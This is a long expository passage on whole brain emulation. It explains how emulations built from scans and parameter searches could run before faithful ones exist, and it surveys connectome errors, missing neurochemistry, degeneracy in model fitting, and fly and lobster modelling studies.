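# Risks of imperfect brain emulations arriving before faithful ones

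## What a brain emulation is and how it can be imperfect

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain, so that it behaves as that brain would, and for the same reasons. Science fiction writers have long called this "uploading". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the idea its standard technical form by setting out what one would have to measure, build and compute to copy a human brain into software.

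Nobody has emulated a human brain. Existing whole-brain models are of small animals such as worms, larval fish and fruit flies, and they leave out much of what a complete emulation would contain, including most chemical signalling and most learning. If human brains are ever emulated, crude versions might therefore be running before anyone can make a good one.

### Emulation, simulation and imitation

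In computing, an emulator lets one machine run another machine's programs by reproducing its low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish this from simulation, which matches only outward results, and define the difference formally. Suppose a brain in state x(t) at time t receives input I. Its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its observable output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A program has its own states X(t), a rule F for updating them and an output function G. The program simulates the brain if, starting from roughly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Its outputs then come from the same process as the brain's rather than from a cleverly chosen G.

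Taken literally, this is too strict, because chaotic systems magnify tiny differences in their starting state. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so no program would track a living brain for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore allow for noise. If a model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, the model behaves as the original might have. By this standard, a *faithful emulation* goes on thinking, learning and choosing as the original would, within the original's normal variation. An *imperfect emulation* runs and produces recognisable behaviour but departs from the original in ways that matter. A *partial emulation* is a working model of some part or function of a brain, such as one circuit or one learning rule.

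A chatbot that imitates a person is none of these. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, take the case of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's views. But the diary holds far less information than the brain behind it, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. Asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would probably produce a plausible invention, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. (People invent memories too, so one false answer would not settle which kind of program one was talking to.)

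The phrase "digital twin" obscures the difference between an emulation and a simulation. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a digital twin of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields, which reflect the combined activity of many neurons. However well the model predicts these signals, no part of it will correspond to a particular neuron or synapse, so it will be a simulation at that level of detail.

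### From tissue to a running program

Ideally, researchers start by recording the brain's neurons in action while it is alive, because modellers later need those recordings to set up the model and check it. But Zanichelli and colleagues note that in people, researchers can make such recordings only in clinical settings, and only from very small volumes of tissue.

The rest of the procedure, in its most practical form, destroys the brain. Technicians first fix the tissue with chemicals that hold its structure in place. This stops all activity, and anything the brain held only as a pattern of firing is lost. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the emulation to have amnesia for the time just before fixation. They doubt that it would lose more than that, since people have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity had stopped for a while.

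Machines then cut the tissue into sections some tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. The resolution must be this fine because the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres across. Software traces each neuron from image to image, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a map of the brain's neurons and the synapses, or junctions, between them.

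A connectome shows which connections exist, but it can't be run as a simulation on its own. *ApproxBrain* (2026) points out that the fly connectome leaves open which neurons are enough to produce a given computation. A working model also needs an equation for each neuron. In a simple one, the neuron fires when the sum of its inputs crosses a threshold; a detailed one tracks the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Both kinds have unknown parameters, such as how fast the cell recovers after firing or how strongly a given synapse acts. Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the 2025 report, puts the number at hundreds or more for a single neuron with a few synapses in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). Electron microscopy reveals little of the chemistry that determines these values. If modellers have recordings, they adjust the values until the model neurons fire like the real ones.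 Otherwise they have to infer the values from anatomy, which leaves a great deal undetermined.

Once every blank has a value, a computer can run the whole network forward in time. The network also needs a body, real or simulated. In Sandberg and Bostrom's design, one program turns the brain model's motor signals into movement and sends sensations back, while another simulates surroundings to see and touch. A robot could replace both programs. A human emulation that runs for long would need a body and surroundings of some sort, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within days. The spinal cord also learns, and a scan of the brain alone would miss what it has learned. A generic spinal cord might work, but Sandberg and Bostrom compare adjusting to one with rehabilitation after an injury, in which the emulation would spend months of subjective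 time effectively paralysed.

This procedure does not involve trying to understand how the brain as a whole thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that it is enough to know the parts and the local rules by which they affect one another, and they acknowledge that the method depends on this hypothesis. Even if they are right, the builders of a flawed emulation might have no theory they could use to work out what had gone wrong.

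The local rules operate at very different speeds. *Fast dynamics* are the ways neurons respond to input over milliseconds to seconds, and a person relies on them to catch a falling cup. *Plasticity rules* govern how synapses and neurons change over minutes to years. People need these changes to remember a new neighbour's name a week later. Some of the changes alter a neuron's shape. The small spines on which many synapses sit can change within hours to days, and a neuron's branches extend and retract over months. A scan captures the brain at one instant, so it may show how large a synapse is, but it does not directly show how experience would have changed that synapse next. Someone could therefore build a *frozen emulation*, with fast dynamics but no long-term plasticity, which might hold a conversation but form no lasting memory of it.

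### How much has to be right

Sandberg and Bostrom define nine ascending levels of success. They did not grade imperfect emulations, so the right-hand column below is inferred from their criteria.

| Level | Criterion | Within reach of an imperfect human emulation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1a Parts list | Inventory of the brain's components at some scale, with their properties and interactions | Data only; nothing runs yet |
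| 1b Complete scan | High-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain | Data only |
| 2 Brain database | Scan and parts list joined, object by object | Data only, possibly with gaps |
| 3 Functional emulation | A substantial range of basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness | Yes |
| 4 Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning capacity | In part; a frozen emulation fails |
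| 5 Individual emulation | Activity closer to the original brain's than to any other's, with most memories and skills kept | Possibly |
| 6a Social role-fit emulation | Able to fill a social role, such as a normal human job | For some roles |
| 6b Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original's | Unknown |
| 6c Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original person | Disputed even for a faithful emulation |

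An imperfect emulation need not meet these levels in order. Level 5 partly requires that the emulation resemble its original more than it resembles anyone else. A man with severe amnesia still resembles his former self more than he resembles his brother. Similarly, a frozen emulation with its old memories intact might come close to level 5 while failing level 4 outright. It might also do a job that requires little new learning. Sandberg and Bostrom note that it is not obvious how the level 6 criteria relate to the lower ones. A faithful emulation, as the term is used here, must meet both level 4 and level 5.

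Level 6b depends on a philosophical dispute. Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More*, grants that a belief may be defined by its role among other mental states, and a copy could reproduce that role. The experience of seeing green seems less likely to be defined by such a role. Whether a copy of the brain's wiring would feel anything therefore depends on which theory of consciousness is true.

How finely to model the brain is a separate choice, and Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 levels of detail, from coarsest to finest. The first three treat the brain as (1) abstract information-processing modules, (2) connected regions or (3) populations of neurons with average activity. The next four model (4) networks of individual spiking neurons, (5) the electrical state of each part of each neuron, (6) the concentrations of transmitters and metabolites and (7) proteins and gene expression. The last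 four model (8) the states of protein complexes, (9) the distribution of those complexes within the cell, (10) the random behaviour of single molecules and (11) quantum interactions.

In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most experts thought that a model somewhere between levels 4 and 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two suspected that elements of levels 8 or 9 might be needed at first. These views all depend on scale separation, which means that large-scale behaviour does not depend on small-scale detail. Physicists can predict a laser's light without following each atom because lasers have this property, but turbulent water lacks it. If the brain has no suitable scale below which detail can be ignored, no model at a manageable resolution can become an emulation, however good its data.

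### Missing parts, wrong parts and fitted parts

The simplest way for an emulation to be imperfect is to leave out part of the brain's biology. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how large numbers of neurons respond, are the obvious candidates because they affect mood, learning and perception, and scientists have not identified them all. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom judged it "very likely" that an emulation would need the undiscovered ones, and "possible" that it would need glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Zanichelli and colleagues still list as unresolved which biological details are necessary.

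An emulation can also include a part but model it incorrectly. Tracing software sometimes merges two neurons into one or splits one into pieces, and a modeller may mark an inhibitory synapse as excitatory. Independent mistakes like these partly cancel out across thousands of synapses, but a *systematic error*, which many components share, does not. For example, modellers may have to judge from a neuron's shape whether its synapses excite or inhibit. If shape is a poor guide for some class of cell, they will mislabel the synapses of every cell in that class, which shifts the whole network in one direction.

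In the largest attempt at human scale, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, as many as a human brain has. According to Schons, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The result was not an emulation of the person scanned, but it did run, simulating about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed.

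The third kind of imperfection is harder to notice. When modellers cannot measure a value, they can try many and keep those that score best on some target, such as matching recorded activity or producing a steady gait. This *tuning by search* is vulnerable to *degeneracy*, meaning that different settings can produce the same observed activity or behaviour. For example, suppose a signal passes through two synapses, each of which multiplies it. Strengths of 2 and 6 multiply it by 12, and so do strengths of 3 and 4, so modellers cannot distinguish the two settings by measuring only the final output. But if learning then adds 1 to the strength of the first synapse, the totals become 18 and 16. A fitted part can therefore pass every check it was tuned on and still go wrong when conditions change.

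### The gap

The basic reason to think that crude emulations could come first is that a program will run as soon as every parameter has a value, whether or not the value is right. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, maps of ever-larger brains are becoming feasible, but recordings of single neurons in those brains will stay sparse for the foreseeable future. Someone could then have a complete human connectome and still have to guess at much of what its neurons do. Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, which would make them generic people rather than copies of anyone in particular.

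In this report, *the gap* means the period in which imperfect human emulations can run but faithful ones cannot. It might never occur. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to learn how structure determines function in small animals, where they can measure both, and then apply the method to mammals. If that succeeds before anyone scans a whole human brain, the first human emulation could be a good one. The gap also requires a middle range of quality, in which an emulation is wrong in important ways but still behaves recognisably. If guessed parameters produce only silence or seizures until nearly everything is right, early runs will fail without producing imperfect minds.

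If crude emulations do arrive before faithful ones, they would be an unfamiliar kind of mind. A faithful emulation would have the character of a known person, and ordinary AI has no human original. A crude emulation could have someone's memories and manner but altered motives, or could suffer from its own defects. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, argue that even an exact copy would inherit the human brain's susceptibility to mental illness. They add that flaws introduced in construction would be a second source of disorder, but do not examine it. An imperfect emulation would have both sources of disorder. It is unclear whether crude emulations could come first, and whether they would then bring dangers that neither faithful emulations nor ordinary AI would.

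## Finding where an emulation departs from the brain

An emulation can go wrong at every step from the scan to the simulated body. Researchers can hardly measure some of these errors at all, and the ones they can already measure well are mostly not the ones likely to do the most harm.

### Missed and false connections

The best figures for how accurately software finds synapses in a mammal's brain come from a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, used software to identify 524 million synapses in it. They compared the software's results with those of people who marked all 8,611 synapses in 70 small blocks, and estimated that the software finds 89% of real synapses and that 96% of the synapses it identifies are real.

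Missing 11% of synapses can mean missing less than 11% of connections, because two connected neurons may share several synapses. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* puts the average at 4.3 for excitatory connections in mammalian cortex, and estimates that software detecting 65.1% of synapses could find 97% of connected pairs. If each synapse independently has a 34.9% chance of being missed, the chance of missing all the synapses in a pair that shares four is 0.349⁴, or about 1.5%. The chance rises for pairs with fewer synapses, reaching 34.9% for a pair that shares only one. In the mouse data, pairs of pyramidal cells (the cortex's main excitatory neurons) rarely share four or more.

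Breaks in axons do more damage. An axon one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, and a single tracing mistake can detach everything beyond it. Bae and colleagues separated 84,035 neurons from one another, but by September 2024 proofreaders had worked on the axons of only 1,433. Even for one fully checked cell, a quarter of its 1,412 output synapses connected to loose fragments that nobody had traced to a cell body. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that if synapses hold memories, missing ones could erase or distort them, and the emulation would seem to have amnesia for parts of its past.

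False connections often arise when tracing software merges two neurons. In the mouse data, more than 10,000 pairs of neurons at first appeared to share four or more synapses, but about 97% of these were merge errors, according to *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics*. A modeller who mainly trusted the connections that looked strongest would have built mostly false ones into the model.

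False connections may also do more harm than missed ones. *Estimating the impact of structural directionality* (2018) describes an earlier experiment by Zalesky and colleagues, who added and removed links in brain networks. Added links distorted standard network measures at least twice as much as removed ones, probably because brain networks consist of clusters and a false link can join two that should be separate. But those networks were maps of large fibre tracts, and nobody has shown that the ratio holds for synapses.

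The effect of these errors on a working model is clearer in flies. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) examined the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Two public databases held maps of this circuit from the same male fly, but one lacked about 19% of the connections in the other. Every shared connection had the same number of synapses in both maps, which suggests that a filtering rule had dropped whole connections. Differences between reconstructions were comparable to those between individual flies and were enough to break trained models of the circuit. If the same were true of a human scan, builders could not easily tell whether an emulation's quirks came from the person or the software.

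At least people can find these mistakes by looking at the images again. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* puts the proofreading of one male fly's nervous system at 44 person-years, but the labor required is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an AI system, PATHFINDER, that increased proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images of brain tissue.

### Receptors and channels

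Electron microscopy misses chemical details such as the receptors on the receiving cell, which determine what a transmitter does. Dopamine, for example, makes some neurons more excitable and others less, depending on the receptor. A model with the wrong receptor would get a connection's effect wrong even if it put the connection in the right place.

Modellers can estimate a synapse's strength from its size, which the images show. Zanichelli and colleagues cite experiments on slices of mouse cortex in which larger synapses were reliably stronger. Modellers cannot estimate receptor type this way.

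A newer method, expansion microscopy, can show some of the missing chemistry. Technicians embed the tissue in a gel that swells, which spreads the tissue's contents far enough apart for an ordinary light microscope to resolve them. They can then attach fluorescent labels to chosen proteins. In 2025 a version called LICONN traced neurons about as accurately as electron microscopy while also distinguishing excitatory from inhibitory synapses. It also revealed direct electrical links between cells, called gap junctions, which electron microscopy usually misses.

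LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would need roughly 900,000 years to image a human brain, although Zanichelli and colleagues expect faster optics to reduce this time greatly. Choosing which proteins to label may be a harder problem, because the images would not show a receptor that nobody had thought important enough to label.

### Simplified neurons

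The simplest common model of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has a single voltage that leaks over time, triggers a spike when it reaches a threshold, and then resets. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* used this model for the fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and connection strengths taken from the wiring map. The simulation accurately predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to extend its proboscis towards it, so even this crude neuron model is good enough for some simple behaviour.

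Simple neuron models leave out a lot, though. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron does not fire in bursts, its threshold does not shift, and it has no branches. In a real neuron, several inputs that arrive together on one branch can set off a local spike there, so the position of a synapse matters as well as its strength. Modellers reproduce this by dividing the cell into compartments, each with its own voltage, and a detailed model may have thousands of them.

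Simulating more compartments takes more computing, so modellers merge them. Linssen and Koene report that the error grows gradually as the number of compartments falls, and that there is no established rule for how many are enough. Zanichelli and colleagues think that two to five would be enough in many situations. The number needed depends partly on the test, because a neuron model with few compartments might respond correctly to simple inputs but fail on complicated ones.

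Researchers can measure a model's error very well for a single cell by sealing a glass electrode to the cell's membrane, injecting current and comparing the real voltage with the model's. But the work is slow, and they can record only a few cells at a time. So they can learn how well a model fits a typical cell of some type, but not how well it fits each neuron in a particular brain.

### Neuromodulators, glia and hormones

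An emulation without neuromodulators would run in one fixed chemical state. It might have no equivalent of becoming drowsy, or of becoming alert after a loud noise. Subtler losses would be easier to overlook. Linssen and Koene give the example of COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. A common variant of its gene is associated with better working memory, so an emulation that cleared dopamine slightly too fast might have a slightly worse memory than its original.

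Researchers can now watch some of these chemicals using sensor proteins that light up when a particular molecule binds to them. One dopamine sensor responds within about 10 milliseconds. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, validated sensors exist for only 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides, out of hundreds of known signals. Researchers also can't routinely use the sensors in people, because neurons have to make the sensors themselves, which requires either breeding modified animals or delivering the genes with a virus.

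Glia are easier to see than to model. The mouse reconstruction includes many astrocytes and microglia, two of the main kinds, but modellers cannot tell from their shapes how much they contribute to thought. A blood test can measure many hormones in a living person, but modellers would still have to know what each hormone does to each type of neuron.

### Plasticity rules

Anyone who met a frozen emulation twice would notice that it had no long-term plasticity. Wrong plasticity rules would be harder to spot, because the emulation would start out as good as its scan and the error would grow with experience. Suppose a rule strengthens a frequently used synapse by an extra 1% every day, and nothing corrects this. After a year, the synapse would be about 38 times as strong as it should be (1.01³⁶⁵). Brains have mechanisms that prevent such runaway growth, but modellers would have to get those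 right too.

The best-known rule for how synapses change is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. A synapse becomes stronger if the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if they fire in the reverse order. The rule is incomplete, since the change also depends on how often the neurons fire and whether they fire in bursts. Forming lasting memories also involves neurons switching genes on and off and making new proteins.

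Researchers can measure short-term changes in a synapse, which fade within seconds, by recording from the two neurons it connects. Long-term changes take hours or days and depend on chemistry that is difficult to follow in living tissue. Electron microscopy can't help much because it can't image the same synapse before and after learning. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers largely can't track such structural changes reliably. Errors in how an emulation reproduces long-term changes are probably the ones that builders could least expect to measure in advance.

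### Time steps and rounding

A digital computer has to simulate the brain's continuous changes in small time steps. If the steps are too long, neurons that should fire at slightly different moments fire in the same step. Linssen and Koene describe this false synchrony, which gradually disappears as the steps get shorter. But halving the step length typically doubles the computation, and modellers often choose the length by rule of thumb.

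Computers must also round numbers. Scientific software normally uses 64 bits for each value, but some brain models use 8 or fewer to save memory. With 8 bits, a synaptic strength between 0 and 1 can have only 256 values, about 0.004 apart. If an experience should strengthen a synapse by 0.001, the computer rounds the result back to the original value. Even with a perfect plasticity rule, the emulation would not learn from a thousand such experiences, because each change would be rounded away.

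Numerical errors are the easiest to measure because builders don't need a brain for comparison. They can rerun the same model with shorter time steps or higher numerical precision and see what changes. In a chaotic network, individual spikes may not match between runs, but firing rates and synchrony should stay the same.

### A missing body

An emulation needs some kind of body, but it is less clear that the body must resemble the original one. Zanichelli and colleagues present arguments for both sides. People adapt their movements through practice to the length of their limbs and the strength of their muscles, and chemicals from the body constantly affect mood and drives. But people who lose limbs or receive cochlear implants remain who they were. This second argument is persuasive about memory and identity but weaker about temperament, because someone who loses a leg keeps the glands that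 produce their hormones.

Software from biomechanics and robotics can already simulate muscles, joints and contact with the ground in considerable detail. The body's chemistry would need a separate model.

A simulated body can also hide errors in a brain model. In 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a model of the fly brain to a virtual fly and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. But the brain model only chose among actions such as walking, turning and grooming. Ready-made controllers moved the legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this. Critics pointed out that a short script could have replaced the brain model and produced much the same video.

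### Why shared errors do more harm

The size of an error often matters less than whether other components share it. Suppose a neuron receives input from 10,000 synapses, all active at once and each with a true strength of 1, so the true total is 10,000. If the model's strengths are wrong by 10% on average, independently, some will be too high and others too low, and the errors will mostly cancel. The typical error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of synapses, so it is 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, or about 0.1% of the neuron's input. If every synapse is instead 10% too strong, the total is 11,000 and the input is wrong by 10%, which is 100 times as much.

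Averaging works less well when a few synapses dominate. If 25 strong ones supply half the neuron's input, their independent errors alone would make the total wrong by about 1%. Some functions may also depend on small groups of neurons, where there are few errors to average.

Shared errors are even more serious when large signals nearly cancel. Neurons receive both excitation and inhibition, and respond to the difference. Suppose excitation is 100 and inhibition is 95, so the net drive is 5. If all excitation rises by 5%, the net drive doubles to 10. If excitation falls by 5%, the net drive disappears. But if excitation and inhibition both rise by 5%, the net drive increases only to 5.25. An error that affects only one side is therefore much more dangerous, and might produce something like a psychiatric or neurological disorder.

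Independent errors would have a mild effect. If excitation and inhibition each came from 10,000 equal synapses with random 10% errors, the net drive would typically be wrong by about 3%.

Most of the errors described above are shared across many cells. Scattered missed synapses are largely independent errors, but a mistake about one cell type's receptors affects every cell of that type. A missing neuromodulator or a wrong plasticity rule could affect most of the brain. An emulation also may not be able to correct itself. Living neurons that receive too much input can slowly become less sensitive, but a frozen emulation lacks such slow adjustments.

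This affects how builders should spend their money. Linssen and Koene treat every design choice as a tradeoff, because each added detail requires more data, storage and computing, and the time to fit a model rises steeply with the number of interacting variables. Most of the choices are matters of degree, and they see no way to know in advance whether extra numerical precision would improve an emulation more than extra compartments would. The arithmetic suggests at least one priority. Once proofreaders have repaired the large breaks in axons, a laboratory would probably gain more from identifying the receptors of one common cell type than from finding the last few scattered synapses.

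Linssen and Koene also warn that small effects could interact to produce large ones. They cite studies of more than 200,000 people that found hundreds of genetic locations associated with intelligence, each with a tiny effect. These studies are better evidence that small effects add up than that they interact, but many small errors in an emulation could still add up to a large one if they were in the same direction.

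### Pruned networks and LSD

Eon's announcement prompted a 2026 online forum exchange about how much error a brain can tolerate. One commenter was optimistic about imperfect uploads because artificial neural networks often keep working after engineers prune them, round their numbers or add noise. The commenter argued that brains should be at least as robust, since they evolved to work in much noisier conditions than computers do. The commenter also expected individual neurons to matter less in larger brains, which would make simplified neurons more acceptable in a human emulation than in a worm emulation.

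The second commenter replied that rounding produces mostly independent errors, whereas a wrong or missing part would affect the whole model. The commenter's example was LSD. If about 1 microgram of a 100-microgram dose reaches the brain, there are roughly 10 molecules per synapse, which is enough to profoundly change how a person perceives and thinks. In the commenter's terms, the drug moves the brain into a different *attractor*, a pattern of activity that a network settles into and returns to after small disturbances. An emulation that lacked an important signalling pathway might seem fine until a situation arose where the pathway mattered.

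The first commenter answered that LSD already has marked effects on small groups of neurons in a dish, so it is not a tiny error that grows as it spreads through the brain. Researchers could therefore compare a model with a small piece of living tissue to see if every simulated neuron was behaving as though drugged. With enough such checks, they might remove the worst shared errors and leave the brain's natural robustness to deal with the rest.

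The argument from artificial networks makes it plausible that an emulation could survive many independent errors, but it does not show that the emulation would still be the same person. Engineers usually prune the connections that matter least, often retrain the network afterwards, and judge the result by its score on a task. By that standard, a network is undamaged if it gives the same answers, but a person whose temperament changed would have lost something even if they could still do their job.

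LSD shows that a chemically specific change across the brain can alter a whole mind without stopping it from working. But the number of molecules is a poor guide to the size of the disturbance, because the drug acts strongly on particular receptors. One powerful drug also doesn't show that every missing chemical would matter as much. Builders might be able to omit many chemicals safely, but they would need to test each one first.

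The proposal to test small tissue samples is the most useful part of the exchange, because averaging also helps researchers find shared errors. Suppose a model makes the excitation of one cell type 5% too strong, and real cells of that type vary by 30% around their average. A recording from a single cell would not reveal the error. With 144 cells, the uncertainty in the average falls to 2.5%, and a 5% discrepancy starts to become detectable.

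But this works only if researchers measure the right quantity under the right conditions. Tests on a slice of cortex will not show that an emulation lacks a response to a hormone unless someone adds the hormone. They would also be poor at detecting errors that arise only when distant brain regions interact, or errors in a plasticity rule that take months to appear.

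## Filling missing data by search

Tests on living tissue can correct a model only where someone has measured the tissue. Builders would probably have to set most of the values in a model of a human brain by search, which can produce a working program without showing whether it works the way the person's brain did.

### How a search works

Modellers first fix the parameters that the scan shows or that other laboratories have measured in similar cells, and leave the rest free. The free ones might include how fast each type of cell recovers after firing. Next they choose a target and a formula that scores how close a run of the model comes to it. The computer runs the model with some starting values, scores the result, adjusts the values and repeats until the score stops improving. The modellers keep the values that scored best.

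When a model has only a few free parameters, a computer can try every combination of values. Five possible values for each of 10 parameters make about 10 million combinations. But five values for each of 734 parameters, the number in one model of the fly's visual system, make about 10⁵¹³, far more than any computer could test. Larger models therefore use gradient descent, the method engineers use to train AI systems. The computer calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would improve or worsen the score, moves every parameter a little in the better direction, and repeats. This is efficient, but searches that start from different values can end at different settings with nearly equal scores.

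The most direct target is recorded brain activity, where candidates score highly if their neurons fire as the real ones did. But the score doesn't depend on unrecorded neurons, or on how the brain would respond in situations that didn't arise during recording.

Behaviour is easier to collect, especially from people, who could supply years of video and writing. But it constrains the inside of the model much less. For example, ready-made controllers move the virtual fly's legs. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), engineers trained them to imitate a real fly's walk, which required no model of the nerve cord.

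Tuning for task success requires no recordings. Modellers pick something the brain can do, such as detecting motion, and reward candidates that do it well. This method treats the original brain's weaknesses as errors. If modellers tuned the emulation of a forgetful man on a memory test, they might give it a better memory than his.

### Twenty million lobster circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed that a search can leave much undetermined even in a tiny circuit. They modelled a group of neurons that drives a rhythm in the lobster's stomach, in which three kinds of cell fire bursts in a fixed order about every 1.5 seconds. Their model had three neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to a level that practically controls the receiving cell, and used five or six versions of each neuron. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations,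 which took several months.

About 4 million of these circuits (20%) fired in the right order. Prinz and her colleagues then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, and accepted only circuits that fell within two standard deviations of the lobster average on all 15. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%. These still included every combination of neuron versions and every strength the researchers had tried for six of the seven synapses, but the seventh synapse had to be weak.

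Even a closer match to the rhythm was not enough to work out the strength of most synapses. The researchers picked three of the successful circuits, one fast, one medium and one slow, and looked for others within 10% of each on every feature. They found 534 for the fast circuit, 633 for the medium one and 207 for the slow one, and most synapses still ranged in strength from absent to overwhelming. The values were not independent of one another, though, since a change in one part had to compensate for a change in another.

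In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether living circuits vary as widely as the models do. If they don't, builders could restrict the search to the settings found in animals. But they would first have to measure those settings in enough animals, and they were searching because they lacked such measurements.

A later experiment on a modified version of the model suggests which gaps matter most. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* reports the effects of disturbing 100 model circuits with different parameters but similar rhythms. The rhythms survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels. If the same is true of larger circuits, this is a problem for emulation, because electron microscopy shows synapses well and channels hardly at all.

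### The same at rest, different under stress

Degeneracy can do harm because settings that give the same output in one condition can give different outputs in another. Suppose a neuron's output at rest is a + b, where a and b are the strengths of two inputs. Under stress, a hormone doubles the effect of the second input, so the output becomes a + 2b. Modellers have recorded the neuron only at rest, when its output was 4. The settings (a, b) = (1, 3) and (3, 1) both fit that recording exactly, but under stress the first gives 7 and the second gives 5. If the person's true setting is (3, 1) and the search settles on (1, 3), the emulated neuron will respond 40% too strongly under stress.

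More recordings at rest would only confirm that a + b = 4, but a single recording under stress would determine both values. If the output is 5, then b must be 1 and a must be 3. But if there is a third input that only tiredness changes, modellers would also have to record the neuron when the person is tired. A brain passes through many such states, including hunger, fever, grief and drunkenness, and a search can fit only the states that builders thought to include.

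Prinz and colleagues similarly suggested that a model of their lobster circuits might have fewer possible settings if it had to reproduce all the rhythms that real circuits produce under different neuromodulators.

### Two fly models

Modellers fixed the wiring in two models from 2024 but left different amounts to the search. The whole-brain model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, by Philip Shiu and colleagues, had only one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse on the receiving neuron's voltage. All its neurons had the same properties, which the researchers took from earlier work.

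The researchers tested 164 of the model's predictions, many of them by using light to switch particular neurons on or off in living flies, and 91% were correct. That figure somewhat overstates the model's skill. In one experiment, they activated 106 types of neuron to see which would make the fly extend its proboscis, and the model was right about 101 (95%). But only 14 types had any effect, so guessing "no effect" every time would have scored 87%. Without this experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%.

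The result clearly depended largely on the wiring. With the real connection strengths, stimulating sugar-sensing neurons activated a key feeding neuron in every run. When the researchers shuffled the strengths at random, the same stimulation activated that neuron in only 1 run out of 100.

The model failed on some inhibitory neurons because every neuron in it is silent until stimulated, so an inhibitory neuron activated on its own has nothing to inhibit. It also failed on a type of cell that probably acts through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. With one free parameter, a search has little room to settle on a wrong solution, but it also can't compensate for missing biology. The review *Connectomes* describes such simulations as twins of the wiring, running in a single state, rather than of a living, changing brain.

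*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp et al., 2024) left much more to the search. Its model has 45,669 neurons, of 64 types that help a fly see motion, and about 1.5 million connections. The researchers assumed that all cells of a type behave alike, which reduced the unknowns to 734. They used gradient descent to train the model to estimate the direction and speed of movement in video clips, without giving it any recordings of neural activity.

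They trained 50 versions from the same wiring and compared the best 10 with the results of 26 earlier studies. Taken together, these 10 correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 cell types where experiments had established the answer, and correctly identified the cells that respond to movement in particular directions. Versions with the real wiring but random parameters predicted light and dark preferences well but direction preferences badly, so training had supplied something the wiring alone did not.

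But good performance did not guarantee the right mechanism. In real flies, T4c cells respond to upward movement. Among the 50 versions, T4c preferred upward movement in one group, downward movement in another, and no direction in a third. The average task error was 5.297 in the upward group and 5.316 in the downward group, a difference of less than 0.4%. The light and dark preferences of Mi4 and Mi9, two types of cell that inhibit T4c, were swapped between these two groups.

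The task probably allowed this because the researchers trained a separate decoder alongside each model to turn its activity into an estimate of motion. A decoder can learn that T4c activity means "down" as easily as "up". A whole brain has no such flexible decoder, so if builders joined the wrong version to a faithful model of the rest of the fly, the fly might steer the wrong way. Eon Systems did connect this visual model to the whole-brain model in its virtual fly, but describes the visual activity as somewhat "decorative" because that activity hardly affects what the fly does.

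### Models fitted to recordings

Lappalainen and colleagues also found that a single measurement could rule out the wrong group. T4c prefers upward movement, and the versions in which it does also have the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. A complete connectome and recordings from a few neurons might therefore be enough to determine what all the other neurons do.

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) tested this with pairs of artificial networks. A teacher network stood in for a brain, and a student network had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest. Some of the teachers used real wiring, from the circuits that control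 movement in fly larvae and track direction in adult flies.

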